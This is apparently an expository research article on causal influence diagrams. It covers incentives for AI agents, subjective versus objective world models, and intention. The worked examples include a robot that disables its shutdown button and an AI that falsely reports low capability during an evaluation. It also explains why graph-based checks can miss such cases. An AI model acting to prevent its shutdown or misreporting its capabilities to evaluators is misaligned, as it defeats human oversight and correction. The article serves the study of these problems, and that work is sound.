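# When an Agent's World Model Differs from Its Designer's Causal Graph

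## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives read from them

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects that marks an agent's decisions and the quantity it maximises. It developed from the influence diagram, which people used in decision analysis to make better decisions. AI safety researchers now draw an AI system's situation as a diagram and work out from it what the system would gain from knowing, what it would react to, and what it would gain from controlling. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the definitions that most later work builds on. The method needs no access to the system's internals, but it assumes that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*).

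The shutdown button is a natural test case because a system that gets more reward by running than by stopping may have a reason to ignore or disable the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal that designers instead build an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button and does not try to prevent or cause the pressing. A designer can use a diagram to look for this kind of problem before training anything. But a trained agent acts on the model of the world it has learned, which may differ from the designer's diagram. How much that difference matters is hard to discuss without exact definitions of the graph and the incentives.

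### Nodes, arrows and functions

The graph is directed and acyclic, meaning that every arrow runs from a cause to an effect and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Chance nodes stand for things that happen, a decision node for the agent's choice, and a utility node for a number that the agent maximises (the sum, if there are several). An arrow into a decision is called an information link, and the agent observes only the variables with such links before it decides.

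Take a robot that delivers coffee. A delivery is worth 1 unit of utility. An operator presses the shutdown button with probability 0.2, which stops the delivery. Before it sets off, the robot can disable the button, at a cost of 0.05. Four nodes cover this:

- D, the decision: 1 if the robot disables the button, 0 if it leaves the button alone.
- B, the press: 1 if the operator presses the button.
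- S, the shutdown: 1 if the robot in fact stops.
- U, the utility.

Arrows run from D and B to S, from S to U, and from D directly to U, since disabling lowers U whatever else happens. There are no information links because the robot chooses before it can know about the press.

So far this is only a graph, and no utility can be computed from it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, keep the graph strictly apart from the model, which is the graph plus the numbers, and the distinction turns out to carry a lot of weight. The kind of model needed here is the structural causal influence model. It adds to the graph a function for every variable except the decision, and a probability distribution over the factors that the graph leaves out. All the randomness sits in those unmodelled factors. Once they and the decision have their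 values, everything else follows. For the robot, whatever moves the operator to press is the unmodelled factor, and the functions are:

- B = 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0
- S = B × (1 − D)
- U = 1 − S − 0.05 × D

The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule, possibly random, for choosing what to do based on what it observes. This robot observes nothing, so its policy is either a single action or a probability for each of the two actions. Leaving the button alone yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 and disabling it yields 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the only optimal policy is to disable the button every time.

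An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function of X with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. Its effects travel only forward along arrows. If a passer-by pulls out the robot's battery, S becomes 1 and the coffee does not arrive, but whether the operator pressed the button does not change. Ordinary conditional probabilities are enough to work out these effects. Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that they are not enough for counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in the same case had one thing gone differently. Counterfactuals require the functions, and both response incentives and instrumental control incentives depend on counterfactual comparisons.

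### Value of information

A variable has value of information if the agent could obtain more utility by observing it before deciding. This value is the difference between the best utility attainable with an information link from the variable to the decision and the best attainable without the link.

Suppose the robot knew in advance whether the operator would press the button. It would leave the button alone in the 80% of cases without a press, earning 1, and disable it in the other 20%, earning 0.95. That averages 0.99, against 0.95 without the knowledge, so the press has a value of information of 0.04. This comparison makes sense only for variables that are not downstream of the decision, because a link from a downstream variable such as shutdown back to the decision would create a cycle.

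The graphical test does without the numbers. It relies on d-separation, a set of rules for when knowledge of one variable can be evidence about another, given what somebody already knows. Evidence, unlike influence, can flow against the arrows: a wet street is evidence of rain. Follow a path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check each middle node on the way:

- In a chain (A → M → C) or a fork (A ← M → C), the path is open as long as M is unknown. Knowing M blocks it.
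- In a collider (A → M ← C), the path is blocked as long as M and everything downstream of M are unknown. Knowing M, or one of its effects, opens it.

Colliders are the exception, because observing one can make its independent causes dependent. A button press and a flat battery may be unrelated, but once somebody learns that the robot has stopped and that nobody pressed the button, a flat battery becomes more likely. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are d-separated, and knowing one adds nothing about the other, whatever the probabilities in the model.

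A variable then passes the test for value of information if at least one open path connects it to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. For the press, the path B → S → U is open because the robot does not observe S. The graph therefore admits value of information for the press, meaning that at least one choice of functions and probabilities produces it.

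An observation is requisite if the agent already has it and it passes this test. An agent can ignore a nonrequisite observation without doing any worse. The 2019 paper gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake using data from a fitness tracker. The system receives the user's step count and an estimate of the distance walked, which the tracker computes from the step count alone. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe. The step count is requisite because it serves as a proxy for activity, while the distance estimate is nonrequisite because the known step count blocks its only path to the user's fitness.

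### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable if some intervention on that variable would change the decision while the policy stays fixed. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

The coffee robot as described has no response incentives because it observes nothing. If a camera in the control room lets it see the operator reach for the button in time to act, the diagram gains an information link from B to D. The only optimal policy then disables the button exactly when the operator reaches for it, so there is a response incentive on the press. If spills on the floor also make the operator more likely to press, there is a response incentive on the spill too, even though the robot never sees the floor, because a spill can change the press and the press changes the decision. But the spill has no value of information for this robot, because the robot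 already sees the press and the floor would tell it nothing more that is relevant to its coffee.

The graphical test is whether a directed path from the variable to the decision remains after deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations.

A variable can also have value of information without a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assume that race affects which school a student attended, that the school affects the student's education, and that gender affects nothing relevant. There is a response incentive on race, through the school, but none on gender. If the predictor loses access to the school, the response incentive on race disappears, but race now has value of information because the predictor would use it if it were supplied.

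Designers usually hope for a response incentive on a shutdown button, since an agent that does not respond to the button cannot obey it. But the robot with the camera responds to the button by cutting the wire. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, identify this as a limit of the graphical analysis, which shows whether an agent has an incentive to respond but not whether the response is appropriate.

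### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if its decision can influence the variable and that influence matters to its utility. Whether the agent would gain from controlling the variable is a poor guide to what it will do, because it may have no way to control it. A chess player would gain from an opponent's immediate resignation but has no move that brings it about. Similarly, the robot would earn 1 instead of 0.95 with an operator who never pressed the button, but neither of its actions affects the operator.

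To make that precise, we imagine splitting the decision into two copies. One affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other through every other route. We hold the second copy at the agent's optimal choice, change the first, and check whether expected utility changes.

The robot's optimal choice is to disable the button. The counterfactual holds that choice fixed along every causal path except the one through shutdown, so the robot still loses 0.05. The shutdown variable takes the value it would have had if the robot had left the button alone.

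| The robot's action | Shutdown behaves as if the robot had | Chance of delivery | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | left it alone | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Disables the button | disabled it | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Disables the button | left it alone | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The last row gives the nested counterfactual, which is the utility when shutdown takes the value it would have had under a different decision. Here the robot loses utility through the sabotage but gets no protection from it. Since 0.75 differs from 0.95, and disabling is the only optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on shutdown. In full, Carey and colleagues, who call this a "control incentive", require that for every optimal policy there is some observation that occurs with positive probability, and some alternative decision, for which the two expected utilities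 differ.

The graphical test is the simplest of the three. A variable passes if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Shutdown lies on such a path, but the press does not. Side effects that don't influence utility also fail the test. If disabling the button also switched on a warning light that didn't affect the coffee, the robot would switch on the light every day but have no instrumental control incentive on it.

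The robot can have an instrumental control incentive on shutdown and still leave the button alone. If the penalty for disabling the button rises from 0.05 to 0.25, disabling it yields an expected utility of 0.75 and leaving it alone yields 0.80, so the robot leaves it alone. The incentive remains because expected utility would rise from 0.80 to 1 if the robot kept to this choice but shutdown behaved as if it had disabled the button. That gain of 0.20 is smaller than the 0.25 penalty. Anyone who wants to predict sabotage therefore still has to compare the total expected utility of each choice.

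Designers can also use the test to remove an incentive, by cutting the path. Everitt and colleagues take a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. There is not much to be done about the effect of posts on opinions. The reward is another matter. If the system earns reward for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, the path from changed opinions to reward is gone. (The fix works only if the predictions themselves leave out the effect of earlier posts. Otherwise the changed opinions come back in through the prediction model.)

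### What a path establishes

Carey calls a graphical test sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive on a graph, no decision problem with that graph has the incentive. A test is complete if it rules out the incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. Everitt and colleagues prove that the tests for all three incentives are sound and complete in diagrams with a single decision.

To prove soundness for instrumental control, there are two cases to check. If no directed path leads from the decision to the variable, changing the decision doesn't change the variable. If no directed path leads from the variable to utility, changing the variable doesn't change utility. In both cases the two expected utilities in the definition are equal, for any functions and any probabilities. Completeness requires a model with the incentive for every graph that has a directed path from the decision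 through the variable to utility. In one such model, every variable on the path is 0 or 1, each one after the decision copies the one before it, and everything else is fixed at 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy picks 1 and gets a utility of 1. If the variable had taken the value that follows from picking 0, the agent would have gotten a utility of 0.

The second construction yields one very artificial model on the graph, and the designer's situation may not resemble it. If the probability of a press is zero in the coffee example, the graph and its path are unchanged, but the robot never stops whether or not it disables the button, so the instrumental control incentive is gone. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive for every choice of numbers, while a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible, not how strong it would be.

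Carey and colleagues point out that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy, since an incentive on the proxy can produce the same decisions. For example, a robot with no incentive to control the button is no safer if it has an incentive to control the wire behind it. The proofs also cover only one decision at a time. An analyst can still apply them to a long task by treating the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, but the result no longer shows which step of the task an incentive belongs to.

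The larger condition is that the analyst must know the causal relationships. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that designers often do know them, because many of the arrows follow from their own choices about the agent and its objective. That is a reasonable answer if the functions describe the environment. But the definitions don't specify whether the functions describe the environment or the agent's beliefs about it, and the robot chooses its action using whatever model it learned in training.

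The figures of 0.95 and 0.75 came from the designer's four variables and the arrows between them. Suppose the robot's own model contains no arrow from disabling the button to shutdown, perhaps because it never tried disabling the button when it might have been shut down. In that model, deliveries fail one time in five for reasons the robot cannot influence, and disabling the button wastes 0.05. The robot therefore leaves the button alone, and a prediction that was correct on the designer's graph is wrong about the robot. Another robot might have no separate variable for shutdown, or might treat a button press and a flat battery as the same event. Which conclusions from the designer's graph still hold for such an agent, and how could anyone find out which variables and arrows it has?

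## Deciding whose beliefs the diagram describes

The variables and arrows of the coffee example can describe either the wiring in the building or what the robot expects to happen. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, treat these as the two typical uses of a structural causal influence model. An objective model represents the environment as it is, and a subjective model represents the agent's beliefs about it. Both use the same symbols and arithmetic, so it is easy to switch between readings without noticing.

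An analyst needs the subjective model to predict what the robot will try to do, because the robot picks the action that ranks highest under its own model. Predicting whether the attempt will succeed, and what else it will disturb, requires the objective model. Predicting harm usually requires both. The designer's graph is normally an attempt at the objective model, so even a complete map of the building's wiring doesn't show what the robot believes.

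Ward and colleagues illustrate the difference with an old example from the philosophy of intention. Louis wants to kill his uncle and sets off for the uncle's house. On the way he gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the objective model the pedestrian and the uncle are one person, so a path leads from Louis's driving through the pedestrian's death to the result he wanted. In Louis's subjective model they are two people, and running over the pedestrian has no effect on his uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

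A robot could be in the same position if it unplugged a cable to save power without knowing that the cable carried the shutdown signal. An investigator would find that the shutdown button was disabled and that the robot had a motive for disabling it, but would be wrong to conclude that the robot unplugged the cable for that reason.

### Intention in the agent's own model

Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Ward and colleagues give the case of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car along with it. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want the fire if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of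 the car is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

The formal definition compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative policy π′ that it could have followed. A "setting" is one assignment of values to all the unmodelled factors. We choose some variables and some settings, and in those settings we fix the variables to the values they would have under π. Then we let the agent follow π′ and check whether

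expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with those variables fixed.

If this holds, and would fail for any smaller choice of variables or settings, the agent intends with π to cause those outcomes in those settings. All the expected utilities come from the subjective model.

For the coffee robot with a correct model, π is to disable the button, which earns 0.95, and π′ is to leave it alone, which earns 0.80. The two settings are days with a press and days without. On days with a press, we fix shutdown to the value it has when the robot disables the button, so the robot doesn't stop. Leaving the button alone now earns 1 every day, which is more than 0.95, so the robot intends to prevent shutdown on days with a press. It also keeps running on the other days, but not intentionally, because it would have done so anyway and the requirement to choose the smallest set of settings excludes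 those days.

Intention differs from an instrumental control incentive because it concerns the agent's reasons for the choice it made, rather than whether control over the variable would matter to it. The robot that faces the 0.25 penalty has the incentive on shutdown, but it does not leave the button alone in order to be shut down. If shutdown were fixed to its value under the robot's actual policy, disabling the button would earn 1 − 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.55, which is still less than the 0.80 the robot earns by leaving the button alone.

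Ward and colleagues prove that the path test for instrumental control incentives is also sound and complete for intention, provided the graph is the agent's own. If the agent's subjective graph has no path through shutdown, the agent has no intention about shutdown. But an agent whose graph contains such a path may have one, even if the designer's graph has no path there.

The definition also excludes outcomes that an agent would welcome but believes it cannot affect. For example, a recommender system that earns utility when the user keeps watching also earns full utility when the user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot cause this. Under an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the system would intend the user to "watch" in just these cases. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual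 cause of that outcome in its subjective model.

### Reading intention from behaviour

A trained system's subjective model is difficult to examine, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. Their definition uses a list of every possible intervention on the environment and the policy the agent adopts after each one. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if its policy changes once the outcome is guaranteed. As before, the smallest set of outcomes and settings counts. The observer works with the objective model and need not know the agent's utility function.

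The two definitions agree under two conditions:

- The agent is robustly optimal, which means that after every intervention in the model it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility.
- The agent follows its policy in place of the alternative only when that earns it strictly more.

The proof in one direction is short. Guaranteeing an outcome that a policy already produces doesn't change what the policy earns. If the agent had no subjective intention to cause the outcome, its old policy still earns strictly more after the guarantee than the one it would switch to. Switching would make the agent worse off, so a robustly optimal agent doesn't switch.

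The second condition deals with ties. If disabling the button carried no penalty, disabling it would earn 1 and leaving it alone would earn 0.80. Once somebody guarantees that the robot will not stop, both actions earn 1. A robot that kept disabling the button out of habit would then show no behavioural intention, even though it had started disabling the button to avoid shutdown.

Robust optimality is much more demanding because the agent must respond correctly to every intervention. That includes a disconnected wire, an operator who presses the button every day, and any other change to the variables in the model, whether or not the agent met it in training. The agent must therefore be right about everything that bears on its choice. The robot with the missing arrow fails this condition because it would leave the button alone even if the operator pressed it every day, when disabling it would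 earn 0.95 and leaving it alone would earn 0.

The definitions can give different results when the agent has a false belief. Suppose the button works by radio and the wire that the robot cuts is dead. The robot believes that cutting the wire prevents shutdown, so it subjectively intends to prevent shutdown. In the objective model, shutdown depends only on the press. Fixing shutdown to the value it takes under the robot's policy changes nothing in the world, so the robot still cuts the wire and has no intention to prevent shutdown under the behavioural definition. To detect the attempt, an observer would have to change what the robot believes it is achieving, for example by sending the operator home for the day and letting the robot see this.

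Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to agents from earlier experiments by di Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues. The agents play CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin in front of an agent that had trained on the normal levels, it still ran to the end. By the behavioural definition, it did not intend to get the coin, or at least the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for its policy. The full definition requires checking every minimal set of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues call infeasible in practice. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

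The result is better evidence of what the normally trained agent pursues than of what its model contains. The agent would run to the right in the same way whether it had no variable for the coin, treated the coin and the end of the level as one thing, or represented the coin but had no use for it.

For language models, Ward and colleagues intervene by changing the prompt. They told GPT-4 that the user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to seek emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this change, once help was guaranteed, as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

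They also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. By the definition, GPT-4 also intended the user to say "monkey".

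Their last example is the most useful for an analyst who suspects that the two models differ. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did so. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to know how to make C-4, since it stopped translating once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the added sentence named it, which would put it in Louis's position. Or it may have made the connection from the start, and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The added sentence changed GPT-4's beliefs under the first explanation and its goals under the second.

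These demonstrations use a handful of prompts, and Ward and colleagues warn that answers can depend on small details of wording. A larger problem would remain even with thousands of prompts, because the test assumes that the observer and the agent share a causal model. A surprising result can mean that the agent has a surprising intention or that its causal model differs from the observer's, and the test alone cannot distinguish the two.

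### Beliefs that match the effects of decisions

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe an agent that acts on its own structural causal model, M̂, which can differ from M, the model of the real environment. M̂ has variables, functions and probabilities like those in the coffee example. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises the expected utility E[Y | do(π)], where Y is utility and the expectation comes from M̂. A belief is any probability statement that follows from M̂. Bellot and colleagues claim only that M̂ represents the agent's decision-making in a way that tracks its behaviour, not that the system literally contains such a model.

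The agent is grounded in an environment if M̂ and M give the same joint distribution over all the variables after do(d), for every decision d. Bellot and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that environment.

The robot with the missing arrow is not grounded. It correctly believes that it will stop with probability 0.2 if it leaves the button alone. But it believes the probability is also 0.2 if it disables the button, when the true probability is 0. It is wrong only about the action it never takes, so its experience never contradicts the false belief. Grounding requires correct beliefs about rejected actions too, and an agent that has explored little may not have them.

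Bellot and colleagues also allow approximate grounding, where the two distributions may differ by up to some tolerance. One way to measure the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities the two models assign to any event. For the robot this distance is 0.2. A small distance does not guarantee the right choice. If the operator pressed the button on only 10% of days, the distance would fall to 0.1. Disabling the button would still be better, at 0.95 against 0.90, but the robot would still expect only 0.85 from disabling it and so would leave it alone.

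Even exact grounding covers only the agent's decisions in the environment in question. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, and hidden factors such as fitness affect both blood pressure and the outcome. The AI has learned the exact effects of both treatments. Then it meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues write down two models that agree on everything observable in training and disagree about these new patients. Working through their functions gives the following probabilities of a good outcome:

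| Patients | Model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Both | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Taking the other drug | The true model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Taking the other drug | A possible model of the AI | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with this model would pick treatment 0 for the new patients and help 20% of them instead of 80%. The two models have the same arrows and differ only in their functions. The AI never saw in training how patients would respond at a blood pressure they did not naturally have, so it could be grounded and still be wrong about this. Observed behaviour can sometimes narrow down what a grounded agent will do after such a change, and Bellot and colleagues derive bounds on it.

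### Four combinations of real and believed paths

To predict whether an agent will try to control a variable, an analyst can check both models for a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. For the coffee robot, the objective model contains the path through shutdown if cutting the wire disables the button, but not if the button works by radio. The last column assumes that someone presses the button on 20% of days and that cutting the wire carries a penalty of 0.05.

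| Path in the objective model | Path in the subjective model | Behaviour to expect | The coffee robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent may try to control the variable, and can succeed | Cuts the wire; expects 0.95 and gets 0.95 |
| Yes | No | No deliberate control, though the agent may change the variable by accident | Leaves the wire alone; expects 0.80 and gets 0.80, but could have had 0.95 |
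| No | Yes | The agent may try to control the variable, at a cost and for no gain | Cuts the wire; expects 0.95 and gets 0.75 |
| No | No | No attempt, and nothing to gain from one | Leaves the wire alone; expects 0.80 and gets 0.80 |

A designer who tests only the objective graph will be right about the top and bottom rows. Where only the objective path exists, the designer will expect sabotage that does not happen as long as the robot is unaware of that path. But if the robot cuts the wire by accident and then keeps running despite a press, it may learn the arrow missing from its model. A robot that maximises the same utility will then start cutting the wire on purpose.

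When the path exists only in the robot's beliefs, the designer's graph rules out an incentive to cut the wire, but the robot cuts it anyway. The cut prevents no shutdowns, though it may disable something else that used the same wire. Monitoring the shutdown variable won't reveal the attempt, because the robot stops as often as it would have without the cut. The robot can correct this error from experience more easily, since it expects never to stop but still stops on one day in five. A robot that no longer learns after deployment, however, will keep cutting the wire.

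Control can be futile because there is no path from the agent's decision to the variable, or because there is none from the variable to the agent's goal. The radio button is an example of the first case, since the robot's decision doesn't affect shutdown. In the second case, a robot might wrongly believe that a lit warning lamp delays its deliveries. It would succeed in switching the lamp off but gain nothing. A monitor on the lamp would show the robot successfully controlling a variable that the designer had found no incentive to control.

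Two "yes" entries mean that, in both models, the agent can influence a variable that matters to it. The models may still differ on which action has the desired effect. This difference is common when the variable is another person's decision, since that decision depends on what the person knows and wants.

### Diagrams for agents with different beliefs

A multi-agent influence diagram assigns each decision and utility node to a particular agent. In its standard form, all the agents share one correct model of the situation. To add an agent's own view, *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) proposes solving an influence diagram of that agent's decision and treating the resulting decision rule as a chance variable in a larger network.

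*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer 2014, first appeared in 2008) gives each mental model its own diagram. These diagrams, called "blocks," form a network whose top block usually represents reality or one agent's view of it. A special kind of chance node connects the blocks. Its possible values are the blocks that one agent thinks another may be using to make a given decision, and its probabilities express how sure the first agent is of each.

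Their example of conflicting beliefs comes from baseball. Alice decides whether her runner should try to steal a base, and Bob decides whether to call a pitch-out, a pitch that makes it easier to throw the runner out. The pitch-out raises the chance of throwing out a fast runner from 0.2 to 0.4, and a slow one from 0.6 to 0.8. Bob believes that the runner is slow, but he assigns a probability of 0.8 to Alice believing that the runner is fast. The network needs two blocks with identical arrows, one with a slow runner and one with a fast runner, and a node that holds Bob's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for what Alice believes. In the top block, Alice knows that the runner is slow. Bob is therefore right about the runner but assigns only 0.2 to what Alice actually believes, and a single diagram of the game could not show this.

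Blocks can also refer to each other in a circle, so a finite diagram can represent Bob thinking about what Alice thinks about what Bob thinks, and so on without end.

Gal and Pfeffer also separate an agent's best response, which is what it should do given its beliefs, from the strategy it actually plays. If Bob has a 30% chance of giving in to social pressure and calling a pitch-out, he will call one at least 30% of the time, even if his best response is never to do so. A correct subjective model therefore does not by itself predict behaviour, because the agent may not act on it. Gal and Pfeffer also built a rock-paper-scissors player on such a network, and it outperformed the top programs from a competition without being given their strategies in advance.

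The blocks in the baseball example differ only in one probability. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) emphasizes agents who disagree about the structure of the game itself, including its arrows. Its incomplete-information diagram consists of a set of agents, a set of possible models, and a marker for which model is objectively correct. Each model contains a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) and, for each agent, a probability distribution over all the models. Because the models contain beliefs about models, the structure covers beliefs about beliefs to any depth.

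They also drop the common prior, the assumption that all agents started from the same probabilities and differ only because they have observed different things. They say that networks of influence diagrams depend on this assumption, but Gal and Pfeffer say they relax it in the baseball example. The assumption matters most for an agent that is certain of something false. If an AI gives the true situation probability zero and a human is certain of it, no common prior could have led to both sets of beliefs.

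### An evaluation that the AI misunderstands

Foxabbott and colleagues work through a case of this kind. A human evaluates an AI whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI knows its capability and reports it as high or low, truthfully or not. The human also sees the true capability, reads the report, and decides whether to deploy the AI. The AI gets 1 if it is deployed and −1 otherwise. The human is testing for honesty, and gets 1 for deploying an AI that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that did not, and 0 for not deploying.

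The AI believes it is in a test for dangerous capabilities. Its graph lacks an information link that the true graph has, so in its model the human sees only the report and not the capability. It is also mistaken about what the human wants, believing that the human gets 1 for deploying an AI with low capability and −5 for deploying one with high capability.

With correct beliefs on both sides, the AI would report truthfully and the human would always deploy it, so each would get 1. To find out what happens with the AI's actual beliefs, Foxabbott and colleagues start from the innermost belief and work outwards, computing a best response at each step:

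1. They assume that, in the AI's view, the human expects truthful reports. In the AI's model such a human deploys it exactly when the report is "low".
2. The AI's best response is to report "low" every time. It expects certain deployment and a utility of 1.
3. The human knows what the AI believes and anticipates these reports. Since she also sees the true capability, she deploys the AI exactly when the report matches it.

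The AI's expectation does not depend on the human being naive. Even if the human in the AI's model knew that every report would be "low", deploying would still earn her 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 in that model, which is better than 0.

| Capability | Probability | Report | Human's decision | AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | Low | Deploys | 1 | 1 |
| High | 0.1 | Low | Does not deploy | −1 | 0 |

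The AI's expected utility is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the human's is 0.9. The AI's mistaken model makes these 0.2 and 0.1 lower, respectively, than they would be under truthful reporting. The human loses utility even though she understands the AI's mistake perfectly, because she has to turn away a highly capable AI that she would have deployed if it had told the truth. If she couldn't see the true capability, she would do best to deploy on every "low" report, and her expected utility would be only 0.4.

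In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing only its own policy. These false reports are not an equilibrium of either game taken alone. In the true game, the AI would gain by telling the truth, and in the game the AI imagines, the human cannot compare the report with the capability at all. Foxabbott and colleagues show that the combined structure has Nash equilibria, given finitely many models and actions, and agents who remember their earlier observations and decisions. However, these equilibria can be implausible as predictions. The human is certain that the imagined game is not real, so by her own beliefs she loses nothing by acting randomly in it, and an equilibrium can include such a policy. But the AI believes she is playing that game, so it has good reason to expect her to play sensibly. Working outwards from the innermost belief avoids this problem, though the answer then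 depends on which belief the analyst starts from.

Both graphs contain a path from the AI's report through the human's decision to the AI's utility, so checking for a path does not reveal the problem. The AI has a reason to hide its capability only if it is wrong about both what the human wants and what she can see. If it were wrong only about what she wants, it would expect her to see its capability and ignore the report, so lying would gain it nothing. If it were wrong only about what she can see, and she expected truthful reports, it would expect her to deploy it whatever it reported, so lying would still gain it nothing. Whether current language models have correct beliefs about the purpose of a test is an empirical question, but a designer who checks only the AI's beliefs about the human's goals leaves unchecked its beliefs about what she can observe, which are also needed to produce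 the false reports.

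## Checking whether the agent represents the shutdown button or the reward channel

The AI in the evaluation had the human and her decision in its model, but was wrong about what she could see. An agent can also lack a variable altogether. A robot that has learned only from its own actions and each day's earnings may have nothing in its model that corresponds to shutdown. If no path in the robot's own graph runs through shutdown, then Ward and colleagues' proof implies that the robot has no intention about shutdown, but it may still disable the button.

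### Three robots with the same button

Three hypothetical coffee robots work in the same building. The operator presses the shutdown button on 20% of days. Disabling the button carries a penalty of 0.05 and prevents shutdown.

The full-model robot has the designer's graph and functions, so it disables the button, for 0.95 rather than 0.80.

The missing-arrow robot believes its actions don't affect shutdown. It expects 0.75 if it disables the button and 0.80 if it doesn't, so it leaves the button alone.

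The averaging robot has no variable for the press or for shutdown, so its model represents disabling the button only as an arm movement that tends to come before higher utility. It has tried both actions many times and stores the average utility that followed each. The average is 0.95 for disabling the button and 0.80 for the other action, so it disables the button too.

Unlike the missing-arrow robot, the averaging robot has no false beliefs. Its model contains only the decision and utility, and it is perfectly grounded for those two variables. The model is a coarse-graining of the designer's model, and there are formal rules for when an analyst may drop variables like this. An analyst who found no shutdown variable in this robot and passed it as safe would be wrong from the first day. The designer's graph correctly predicts the robot's behaviour, even though the robot contains nothing like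 that graph.

Ward and colleagues' proof still holds, because the averaging robot doesn't intend to prevent shutdown. But in the earlier table of real and believed paths, it belongs in the row where the analyst should expect control only by accident. Such an accident can happen every day, because the robot repeats whatever has been rewarded.

Now suppose the operator starts pressing the button on only 2% of days, and somebody tells the robots.

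| Robot | Leave / disable at 20% | Choice | Leave / disable after the news | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.80 / 0.95 | Disables | 0.98 / 0.95 | Leaves it alone |
| Missing arrow | 0.80 / 0.75 | Leaves it alone | 0.98 / 0.93 | Leaves it alone |
| Averaging | 0.80 / 0.95 | Disables | 0.80 / 0.95 | Disables |

After the news, the full-model robot changes one probability, recomputes, and stops disabling the button. The averaging robot has no variable representing what the news describes, so it keeps disabling the button and earns 0.95 instead of a possible 0.98.

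It will relearn eventually, but the average that is out of date belongs to the action it no longer takes. If every past day counts equally, that average passes 0.95 only after more than five new days of leaving the button alone for each old one. A robot with 100 old days on record, which leaves the button alone one day in ten to explore, needs about 5,000 days. It would notice a change in the other direction much sooner. If an electrician rewired the button so that disabling it did nothing, the robot would need three new days for each old one, and it would be collecting those nine days in ten. That takes about 330 days. (A robot that gives recent days more weight is faster in both cases.)

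A designer can test whether the robot represents shutdown by changing something that affects its choice only through shutdown, letting it learn of the change from a source other than its own rewards, and observing what it does on the first day after that. If the robot responds immediately, its model contains something that functions as a shutdown variable.

A designer can get this check wrong in two ways. One is to use a change that already occurred in training. If the operator was often visibly away during training, an averaging robot may have kept separate averages for days with and without the operator. It would then pass the check without representing why the operator matters. The other is to make the change in a direction that gives the robot no reason to switch. With the 0.25 penalty, for example, a full-model robot and a missing-arrow robot both leave the button alone at a press probability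 of 0.2, and both still do at 0.02. To tell them apart, the designer has to raise the probability to 0.3, where disabling the button is worth 0.75 and leaving it alone is worth 0.70, and see in a sandbox which robot tries to disable it.

### An action the robot has never tried

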